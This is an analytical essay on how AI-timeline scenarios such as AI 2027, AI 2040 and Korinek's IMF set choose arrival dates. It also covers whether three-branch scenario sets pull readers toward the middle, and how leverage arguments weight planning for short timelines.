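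This comparison covers only sets, so it leaves out the individual authors Kokotajlo (2021) and Aschenbrenner (2024), who each wrote a single story. Sarma and colleagues count *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* among the influential scenarios, and both have transformative AI arriving by about 2030. The plateau scenario in the OECD's set may therefore reach fewer readers than either of these stories, and a count that weights every publication equally would miss this difference.

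## Which date should a single-scenario story use?

A writer who tells only one story, as in *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness*, has to pick one arrival date from the whole distribution. There are four main candidates:

- the mode, or likeliest year
- the median, or even-odds date
- an early percentile, such as the 10th or 20th, chosen as a warning
- the smooth date, when AI would arrive if nothing unexpected delayed it

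The mode, the median and the early percentile all come directly from a timeline distribution. The choice among them hardly matters if the distribution is narrow, but in a broad one they can be many years apart.

| | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Ord, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2027 | 2029 |
| Mode | 2028 | About 2030 |
| Chance of arrival by the mode | 27% | 14% |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |

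Ord's mode in the table comes from the smooth curve fitted to his three percentiles. That curve gives 2030, its most likely year, a chance of only about 5.5%, compared with 3% for 2038. A writer could set a story in 2030 and truthfully call it Ord's most likely year, but 86% of his probability falls later.

### The date if nothing goes wrong

In an online discussion of *AI 2027*, one commenter compared the scenario to a step-by-step project plan that takes four months. But the commenter's best estimate for the project is six months, because delays are likely even though each one is hard to foresee. The six-month estimate is more useful for scheduling other work around the project, while the four-month plan is easier to follow and criticise.

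A small calculation shows how the gap arises. Suppose AI has to pass five milestones in turn, each taking three months, with a 20% chance at each of a setback that adds six months. At every milestone the likeliest result is no setback, so a writer who always chooses the likeliest next event reaches the end in 15 months. But the chance of passing all five without a setback is only

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

The chance of exactly one setback is 41%, which makes 21 months both the median and the mode. With three milestones instead of five, the smooth date would be the median, because the chance of no setbacks would be 0.8³, or just over 50%. A detailed story has many more than three steps, so its smooth date is likely to be too early.

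Good luck can cancel some of the bad, but the total is right-skewed, as timeline distributions are, so surprises usually make it longer.

Lifland described a related problem on AXRP. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any given month, so a writer working month by month would leave it out. But the chance that it happens at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is 60%. Lifland's team tried to avoid this problem, and he thinks they probably should have included more surprises. However, each surprise gives critics an unlikely detail to attack.

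### How *AI 2027* got its date

The authors say they took the first draft's date from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing in January 2024. The commenter with the project plan thought instead that 2027 was the date if there were no delays, and that the authors' later medians allowed for them. Over the fifteen months after January 2024, Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's moved in opposite directions, according to a history compiled by the AI Futures Project.

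| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, that allows time for AI to go from scoring well on benchmarks to doing the real job. Lifland had meanwhile moved his forecast earlier, because early versions of the team's model gave sooner dates than he expected and AI was scoring better than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks.

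By publication, 2027 was no longer either man's median, though it was still Kokotajlo's mode. Astral Codex Ten gave the mode as one reason for keeping the date and added that the date "would be annoying to change". Lifland explained on AXRP that the team could adjust its figures for computing power late in the process without much effect on the plot, but moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Kokotajlo and colleagues had written each period as a continuation of the one before, reached an ending, scrapped the draft and done it all again.

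The timelines forecast published alongside the story served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. They finished it late, and the story's date did not come from it.

One co-author said in the online discussion that the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. This was almost certainly Lifland, since the co-author was replying to a commenter who had contrasted Kokotajlo's 2028 with Lifland's 2031, and conceded that it would have been reasonable to push for a date "in between our views". The other authors had gone along with 2027 because they found it plausible and close to their own modes, mostly 2027 or 2028.

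### When a mode is acceptable

The same co-author proposed that writers could use the mode if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and they are open about doing so.

*AI 2027* seems to pass the first part narrowly. In a reply to a critic of the team's timelines model, Lifland wrote that the updated versions had medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders but still gave about a 25–40% chance of them arriving by the end of 2027. The story has them by about March 2027, so its date must fall at a lower percentile, and the launch post's estimate puts it near the 20th. The result also depends on the disputed assumption that the length of task AI can handle will grow faster than exponentially even before AI speeds up AI research. Lifland said that someone confident this assumption was wrong would get a much lower chance for 2027, though still above 10%.

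Ord's mode, at the 14th percentile, would narrowly fail, which seems right. In a very broad distribution, even the most likely year has a low probability, and small changes in the forecaster's guesses can move it by years, so it represents the rest of the distribution poorly. A writer with Ord's views would do better to set a single story near the median, or to use 2030 and call it a warning.

The record on openness is mixed. The launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", explained the difference between mode and median on the first day. But the scenario's title contains only a year, and it was 22 November 2025 before Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to its foreword saying that 2027 was their mode and that their medians were later. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

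### What readers do with a named year

Critics of the date worried more about public reaction than about percentiles. One commenter predicted that if 2027 passed without superhuman AI, many people would dismiss the authors as "tech-bro idiots" and might miss the point of the scenario. A date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the story relevant for longer and still seemed very soon to most readers. Another critic accused the authors of sacrificing future credibility for attention now, to the detriment of more cautious colleagues.

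The reply in the discussion was that prudence can also favour the earlier date. The argument was that if a serious danger may arrive much sooner than people expect, experts should warn them, even if the experts think such an early arrival is less than 50% likely. The co-author, probably Lifland, gave this argument some weight at the time but wasn't sure it had been decisive, and said the story's potential to spread had not been an explicit consideration.

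A later date would have protected the authors' reputation less than the critics imply. If a story is set at the 20th percentile, there is an 80% chance that its year will pass without the events it depicts, and at the median the chance is still 50%. Only a date far into the tail would be safe, and that would make a poor warning. The critics are right, however, that a reader who remembers only the title can't distinguish a warning about a 20% chance from a failed prediction once the year has passed uneventfully.

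The press coverage of January 2026 bears this out, although the year in question hadn't even begun. After the team published a new model with later dates, The Guardian's headline announced that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post ran similar stories. In its clarification, the AI Futures Project sorted their mistakes into three kinds:

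- Some articles implied that the team had been confident of a 2027 arrival.
- Some compared the old mode with a different statistic from the new model.
- Some attributed the forecast displayed on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when it used Lifland's settings.

The Guardian and the Daily Mirror made all three. The "different statistic" was the date the model gives when every setting is at its median value. That date can differ considerably from the median of many runs with varied settings, for much the same reason that a project plan without delays differs from a realistic estimate. The team made Kokotajlo's settings the website's default to prevent further confusion.

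The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. But the newspapers greatly exaggerated the change by measuring it from a year that neither forecaster had given as a median at publication. The foreword had carried its explanatory note for weeks by then, so a disclosure on the page is evidently not enough to prevent this mistake when the title names a year.

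### From 2030 back to 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo have also checked their story against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the story's 2027 takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, further data had raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives a takeoff from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates don't account for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, or for any extra speed from AI doing the research.

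The team's forecasts began moving earlier again with the April update. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported slightly earlier dates and more confidence in their methods, which now included estimates of AI companies' revenue and of how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

On 10 November they published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". By their reading of METR's report on Anthropic, AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story, although the benchmarks had been behind it in the summer. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

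| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| The existing model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The estimates behind the 2027 forecast largely depend on the same company's recent experience, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent methods would be.

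Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's evidence was only about automating AI research. An AI that could do that might not soon surpass experts in every other field, because the data needed to train it in those fields may be slow to collect. This objection matters for the story's date because *AI 2027* has superintelligence within about a year of automated coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027 would confirm part of that plot, but not that superintelligence soon follows.

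Later in November, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo called the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027", while Erdil's median was 2040. Patel put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20% for Erdil and above 50% for Kokotajlo. A story with that outcome at the end of 2028 would be an early warning for Erdil and slightly later than the median for Kokotajlo, so readers can't tell from the date alone whether a story is an early warning or close to its author's median.

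The history also gives a practical reason not to redate a story whenever the forecast changes. If the team had rewritten *AI 2027* in January 2026 around Kokotajlo's new median, it would have become "AI 2030", and by November the team would have thought it too slow. It is better to leave the story unchanged and publish its current percentile next to it. Readers can then see that, relative to the team's forecast, the same plot was fairly fast in 2025, even faster in January 2026 and close to the central expectation by the end of 2026.

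Even a well-chosen date has limited use for planning. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer. A single story can test a plan for only one of these flaws.

### The two dates in *AI 2040*

The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, close to Kokotajlo's January median for AGI, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

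Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the story, which begins much like *AI 2027*. In the late 2020s the two countries agree to track AI chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect. They set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI on the level of the greatest human experts and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

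The length of the delay is a compromise between giving researchers enough time to solve the safety problem and avoiding the dangers of a long pause. Treaties can collapse, as several on nuclear weapons have. Either country might have hidden up to 1.5% of its chips, and the team calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Training also gets cheaper, so inspectors eventually can't find every computer capable of producing dangerous AI. Together these limits suggest a delay of one or two decades.

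The choice of 2040 within that range is partly a narrative one. The AI systems take over certain safeguards, such as control of nuclear weapons, once people are sure they can trust them, which the team guesses might be around 2040. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards "just for narrative flow". Astral Codex Ten suggests that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be certain superintelligence was safe, people should give them that long.

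*AI 2040* can't substitute for a long-timeline branch, in which transformative AI is hard to build, developers spend the 2030s trying and failing, and governments may see little reason to sign a treaty. In *AI 2040*, governments hold AI back in 2030, when it is about to become superhuman. Even with the delay, AI rivals the best human minds by the mid-2030s, and the economy grows at double-digit and then triple-digit rates. The scenario counts as a short branch under the definitions used to compare published sets, because AI has transformed society by the end of 2035.

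Its probability also comes from a different part of the distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive by the early 2030s without intervention, and a 10% chance that the two governments would then agree on a long delay in time. A future like *AI 2040* has a probability of

0.6 × 0.1 = 6%,

and all of it comes from the early arrivals. Changing the forecast for the 2040s would make no difference. Changing the policy could move the date by decades. In the discussion that followed the announcement, one participant favoured strict limits on the supply of chips, with less effort to hold back better algorithms, and estimated that in many cases this alone would buy 15 to 30 years.

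## Does a three-branch set draw readers to the middle one?

A set with early, middle and late branches is meant to make planners less likely to rely on a single arrival date. Scenario-planning manuals warn that this often fails because readers take the middle branch as the forecast and the other two as its margins of error. If so, a three-branch set has much the same effect as a single story set at the middle date. The warning is plausible, but the experiments usually cited for it did not test this claim.

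### Where the warning comes from

Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell in the 1980s, warned scenario builders about ending up with three scenarios in his 1991 handbook *The Art of the Long View*. He wrote that people new to the method tend to pick one as the "middle" or "most likely" and then treat it as a forecast. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* puts it more bluntly: "Show three and people always pick the middle one." The article bases this on a consultant's 25 years of building scenarios and includes no data on it.

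Many builders trace their methods to Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s. In *Scenarios*, the first of his two 1985 articles, Wack recalls that one of Shell's early scenarios was "surprise-free", copied almost whole from the company's existing plans. He writes that such a scenario rarely comes true but is "essential in the package" (p. 77), because managers who can't find their own outlook anywhere in a set are likely to reject all of it. This is a different problem from readers being drawn to the middle of three branches, which the article doesn't warn about.

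In 1972 Wack's team at Shell presented six scenarios. Three led to an oil supply crisis, and the other three showed how much would have to go right to avoid one. Managers were interested, but no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres prepared for the crisis. The rest had no middle scenario to choose, and seem to have stayed with the future they already expected.

McKinsey's article also reports that business leaders tend to choose the scenarios closest to "reality as they experience it at the time." In scenarios for something like an oil price, which can rise or fall, the branch closest to the present is often the middle one. In most AI sets, it is at the slow end. Given a choice between no AGI, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years, a reader drawn to the middle would pick 20 years, while a reader drawn to the familiar would pick no AGI.

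### What the experiments tested

The best-known evidence that people favour a middle option comes from shopping. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. Another group could also choose a third camera at about $470. In that group 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Among those in the second group who chose one of the original two cameras, 72% chose the $240 one, compared with 50% in the first group. Researchers call this shift towards the middle option the compromise effect.

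Evidence from shoppers' choices is only suggestive for scenarios. A shopper who can't decide how much quality is worth may sensibly choose the middle camera, but someone reading scenarios has to judge which future will happen, and describing a more extreme future doesn't make a milder one more likely.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied scenarios directly in three workshops for American transport agencies, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They had found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgment, all with students as subjects. Their subjects included company owners, transport executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, experts judged 16 investments for a state transport department and 15 for an ocean port. They gave their opinions before reading any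 scenario, after working through one, and after seeing how the investments fared in all of them.

By the end, the experts had changed 55% of their judgments in the first workshop and 69% in the second, but their overall confidence hardly changed. At the port, it averaged 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. After the port experts had worked through one scenario, 63% of their changed judgments about investments useful in that scenario had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. This comparison is partly circular, because the same experts voted on which investments counted as useful. The workshops also had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have changed some opinions. Experts changed 37% of the judgments they had been certain of at the start, compared with 71% of all judgments.

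In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. Their four options were ordered by flexibility, from committing money to specific projects to leaving its use open. The least flexible option got 65% of the choices before the scenarios and 50% after them, while the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. Half the choices were still at one end of the list, so an ordered list doesn't always push people towards its middle.

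None of this tests the warning, because Phadnis and colleagues built their scenarios by crossing different uncertainties and had no low, medium and high versions. Their results do suggest that someone who studies only the middle branch will then favour investments that suit it.

A direct test could copy the camera experiment. One group of readers would see a slow and a moderate AI scenario, and another would see the same two plus a rapid one. Both groups would then estimate how many times as likely the moderate scenario is as the slow one. If the second group gave a higher ratio, adding the rapid scenario would have drawn readers toward the moderate one. A third group could see a plateau scenario with the slow and moderate ones, to test whether the slow scenario gains from being in the middle.

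The format of a question can affect forecasts. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. Murphy replied that this is a problem with measuring very small probabilities. That objection is fair, because no AI scenario in these sets is nearly that unlikely.

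### Korinek's "baseline"

The economist Anton Korinek made one of the clearest three-branch AI sets for the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. His scenarios are:

- Traditional, business as usual: AI automates some cognitive work, but displaced workers move into new and, on average, more productive jobs.
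- Baseline: AI advances gradually and can do all human work after 20 years.
- Aggressive: the same happens within five years.

Korinek thought each of the three scenarios had a probability above 10% and didn't say which was most likely. If the three cover every possibility, the baseline's probability could be anywhere from just over 10% to just under 80%.

The scenarios' labels suggest which one to expect. Economists measure alternatives against a "baseline", and in a budget forecast the baseline is usually also what they expect to happen. "Aggressive" suggests an assumption that goes further than the evidence. An official at a finance ministry could easily plan for AGI in 20 years and use the five-year scenario only as a stress test, although Korinek wanted policymakers to stress-test their policies against all three.

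The middle scenario, the baseline, is also much less moderate than its position suggests, because it is in the middle only by date. In Korinek's economic model, both AGI scenarios end with output growing far faster than today and wages collapsing. A reader who chose the baseline as a compromise between enthusiasts and sceptics would still be accepting the end of most paid work by about 2043. The sceptical scenario assumes that human brains can perform tasks of unlimited complexity, so people can always move on to harder work. The other two assume that there is a limit and that AI will reach it, and there is no halfway position between those assumptions.

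Labels like these can also go out of date. Korinek's aggressive scenario has AGI by the end of 2028, which by November 2026 was close to what the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected.

Korinek later dropped both labels. His slides in the Joint Vienna Institute's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) call the two scenarios "AGI within 20 years" and "AGI within 3-5 years", and again give each a probability of more than 10%. Dates don't suggest a ranking, but these two periods overlap. AGI within five years is also AGI within 20, so a reader who took the names literally would have to consider the 20-year scenario at least as likely.

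A scenario's name can mark it as the default even when the set has no middle scenario. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an IMF workshop that Korinek helped to organise. It concludes that there is no single "baseline" AI future for policymakers to assume, but it calls one of its own two scenarios "baseline diffusion". In both, AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual work by the early 2030s, and they differ in how fast businesses adopt it. The date assumed in an IMF "baseline" had also moved forward by about a decade in under three years, though the thresholds aren't identical.

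### Slow, moderate and rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios for 2030 are the best place to check whether people forecasting AI favor the middle scenario, because several groups have estimated how likely each one is. The slow and rapid scenarios are the ones Murphy and colleagues gave to the expert panel. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.

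Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The averages were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI professionals | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
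| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Every group gave the moderate scenario more than a third of the probability, but it had a clear lead only among the economists and the AI professionals. The public rated the slow and moderate scenarios about equally, and the superforecasters thought the slow one was most likely. In every group, the slow scenario got more than twice as much as the rapid one. A pull towards the present or an honest belief that AI progress was likely to be slow or moderate would explain that gap, but a simple pull to the middle wouldn't.

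The question's wording could have raised the moderate share even without a bias toward the middle option. Respondents had to judge which scenario would be the best match overall, even if progress was fast in some areas and slow in others. They might well have classed a 2030 in which AI outperforms every software engineer but robots still can't reliably unload a dishwasher as moderate, even though neither outcome is moderate on its own.

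They also had to estimate which scenario a panel of experts would choose, and the panel could be wrong. Suppose the true chances are 30% slow, 40% moderate and 30% rapid, and the panel picks a neighbouring scenario by mistake one time in five. Mistakes at either end can only go to the middle, while mistakes in the middle are split between the ends. The chance that the panel chooses moderate is then

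0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.2 × 30% = 44%,

four points above the true figure.

The institute's expert panel seems to favour the middle scenario slightly more. In the corrected wording quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, which leaves about 49% for moderate. These are expected vote shares, so they can't be compared directly with the probabilities in the table.

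The same panel behaved differently on a longer scale, favouring a level near the top. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Experts gave the highest probability, 35%, to level 8, the level of electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, the top of the scale. Each level has a familiar technology as an example, which may help people judge it more by its meaning and less by its position. A longer scale spreads the probability over more levels, so the favourite's smaller share isn't evidence of a weaker pull.

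### Remedies and their costs

McKinsey recommends writing at least four scenarios, so that readers have to decide which way they lean. A set of four has no single middle branch, but readers can still settle on the inner two, as the OECD's experts did when they described what they expected by 2030. Readers can also treat an outer scenario as the default. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change built its 2000 emissions scenarios around four storylines, partly because an even number has no central case. Climate researchers later adopted a standard set of four pathways, and many papers treated the highest one as "business as usual".

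A fourth scenario adds more to write and remember. Wack regretted presenting six in 1972, which he called "far too many". In the sequel, Wack describes telling a well-known futurist that his set of six was "impenetrable". The builder also has to decide where the fourth scenario goes. Adding a plateau to slow, moderate and rapid puts slow and moderate in the middle, while adding something faster than rapid puts moderate and rapid there. If the middle attracts readers, a builder can influence their forecasts just by choosing the extremes.

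An extreme branch may fail to broaden readers' expectations. In *Scenario Planning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker refers to his finding that people asked to give reasons why extreme outcomes might happen sometimes narrowed their range of estimates, because they found the reasons hard to believe. An AI scenario set could have this problem at both ends, since some readers find superintelligence by 2028 absurd and others find a plateau absurd. Making a good case for each of these branches probably helps more than adding a more extreme one.

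Changing the names is easier. McKinsey's article recommends short, memorable titles such as "the long chill" instead of "bull, bear, and base". Such titles don't present one branch as the standard case, but they also don't tell readers when AGI arrives. Dates do, if the periods don't overlap, though they need updating as the years pass. For a timelines set, "AGI by 2030", "AGI from 2031 to 2045" and "no AGI by 2045" would be dull but clear enough, and clarity matters more here.

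When the middle branch isn't the most likely, stating probabilities is the most direct way to keep readers from favoring it. If each of the three branches is given a one-third probability, a reader who sees the figures has no good reason to ignore two of them. Schwartz advised against probabilities because he feared that readers would take only the most likely scenario seriously, which is also why he distrusted sets of three. Korinek's "greater than 10 percent" for every scenario is a useful compromise. It is high enough that policymakers can't dismiss any of them, and it is less likely to need revising than an exact figure.

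Probabilities also have to be for the outcomes readers care about. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal gives the example of a forecaster who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. This forecaster expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't, so the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is 36%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. titotal recommends asking experts directly how likely each kind of progress is, and adding separate questions about the panel's vote so that the institute can still score their accuracy, though this would make the survey longer.

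The most thorough remedy is to write branches that differ in more than speed. McKinsey's article recommends using at least two variables that don't depend on each other. For example, the UK's two scenarios with middling AI capability have opposite results for jobs, so a reader who wants the middle still has to think about what governments and employers do. But such sets are less informative about timelines, because two stories with the same AI progress take space from a later arrival or a plateau, and readers can't easily tell how likely each story is. Such a set suits a labour ministry better than a research funder who mainly needs to know how long there is to prepare.

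### When the middle deserves the attention

Readers are sometimes right to focus on the middle branch. If it holds 70% of the probability, it is the most likely outcome, and a scenario builder who hid that to make the branches look equal would mislead them. Even when the distribution is broad, the median is the best single date for a planner whose losses grow in proportion to the error in either direction.

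McKinsey's article also defends having a base case on practical grounds. A company's leaders can't act on four futures at once, and they "expect and deserve" a specific view from their advisers. The article recommends planning for the likeliest scenario, preparing contingencies for the others, and looking for moves that make sense in most of them. McKinsey's later *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* (2015) is compatible with this, since it warns only against planning for the likeliest scenario "to the exclusion of all others".

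Ignoring the other scenarios would be risky for AI. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave the moderate scenario 47.4% on average, so a planner who prepared only for that scenario would have had a slightly better than even chance of being wrong. A quarter of the economists gave it at least 64.5%, which made it a reasonable base case for them, while another quarter gave it no more than 31.5%. The survey closed in February 2026, before that year's jump in the pace of AI research, so its averages are unsuitable as current weights.

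McKinsey's rule applies to the most likely branch, wherever it falls in the set. The superforecasters' figures would have made slow progress the base case and the moderate scenario the main contingency.

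## Do short timelines deserve more scenarios than their probability warrants?

A planner who knew the exact probability of every timeline might still give an unlikely one more attention than a likely one, if effort there would do more good. Many people who work on AI safety reason this way about short timelines, and they have a strong case for shifting some work towards them. That case only partly supports writing more short-timeline scenarios, because readers usually learn much less from the second such scenario than from the first.

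### Weighting by leverage

In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research agreed that people should plan for a wide range of dates, but thought most people should focus on the early ones because "short timelines have more leverage." Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline turns out to be correct.

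Greenblatt thinks early arrival is more dangerous and that fewer people are preparing for it. The world will also have changed less by then, which makes it easier to work out what would help. He expects work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AI comes late, and others add that work on late arrival can wait. Someone who accepts all this should divide attention by

attention to branch i ∝ p(i) × L(i),

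where p(i) is the branch's probability and L(i) is its leverage. Suppose the short branch has a probability of 20%, and effort there does three times as much good as in any other branch. It scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the other branches together score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The short branch therefore gets

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 43%

of the attention, more than twice its probability. It would need four times the leverage of the others to get half.

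Trevor Levin, who works on American AI policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, published a similar calculation in *Timelines to what?* (2026). Levin replaced the chance of arrival in each period with that period's share of the important decisions about AI, since many of those decisions will come after arrival. The shares are rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with milder multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds.

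| Period | Share of important decisions | Levin's multiplier | Share of attention | With milder multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 28% |

Levin adapted the multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and warns that they may be "totally wrong". With the milder multipliers, the period after 2036 moves from last place to first.

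Levin applies the figures to someone considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028. The student would miss everything before 2029 but be 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the multipliers, the student loses 15 points and gains 40% of 45, or 18, so the degree is just worth taking. With Levin's multipliers, the student loses 44 points and gains 17, so the advice is to skip the degree. With the milder ones, the student loses 24 and gains 19, so skipping it is still better, but only narrowly.

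The probabilities also change. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. If attention to short timelines has three times the leverage, this revision would raise their share of attention from 35% to about 55%.

### Is a more dangerous world easier to help?

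Delaney's version of the argument from danger, in *What timelines to act on*, is that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from AI arriving unusually early. Suppose short timelines have a 20% probability and a 30% risk of catastrophe, while the rest have an 80% probability and a 5% risk. Short timelines then account for 6 percentage points of the total risk and the rest for 4. Someone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe would seem to have good reason to concentrate on short timelines.

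But leverage depends on how much of the risk people can remove, not on how much there is. If we make the simple assumption that a given effort always reduces the odds of catastrophe by the same proportion, it lowers a risk of r by an amount proportional to r × (1 − r). The effort is then about 4.4 times as effective at a 30% risk as at a 5% risk, which would more than justify Levin's multiplier of three. At a 95% risk, though, it is only as effective as at 5%, because the outcome is almost settled in both cases.

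Greenblatt's premise is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks early arrival is risky but survivable. Someone who thinks early arrival is almost hopeless should conclude the opposite and focus on worlds where AI comes late, because they think humanity survives mainly in those. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", after card players who plan for the few draws that could still save them.

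Leverage also depends on how much time is left. If AI arrived within a year, people already senior at AI companies and in governments could still do something, but most others could do very little. Ryan Kidd wrote *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AI timelines* (2023) partly because newcomers were dropping everything for short-timeline projects without the experience to contribute much. A commenter replied that people overestimate the experience required, and that some researchers had made useful contributions within their first year. Both could be right about different people. If so, leverage in the short branch varies among readers of a scenario set.

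### How long does neglect last?

The argument from neglect predates the current concern about early arrival. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Only people already working could help with early arrival, whereas a larger and richer field could deal with late arrival. If each doubling of the work on a problem adds about the same chance of solving it, an extra hour is worth more for early arrival, because less total work will be done on it.

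Cotton-Barratt's first model multiplies three ratios to get the value of an extra unit of early work relative to late work. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the late problem will receive, compared with the early one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

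Multiplying the median estimates gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so early work was about three times as valuable as late work, even though early arrival was much less likely. But the lowest estimates multiply to about 0.12 and the highest to 153. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase now means 1% more in every later year. In that model, early work was only 0.66 times as valuable as late work. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and took the two together as weak support for more work on early arrival.

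A ratio of 3.3 applies only to the next unit of work, because the advantage of working on the neglected problem shrinks as more people move to it. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns, the best division of the total work is proportional to p(i) × L(i) only if L(i) excludes neglect. Two problems that differ only in probability and neglect should end up with work in proportion to their probabilities.

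Even with no leverage multiplier, early arrival should get extra effort now. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving in ten years and an 80% chance of arriving in twenty, and 100 researchers are available throughout. If AI arrives late, they will have 2,000 researcher-years in total. Giving early arrival 20% of that total means 400 researcher-years, all of which must come from the 1,000 available in the first decade. Early arrival should therefore get 40% of the effort now.

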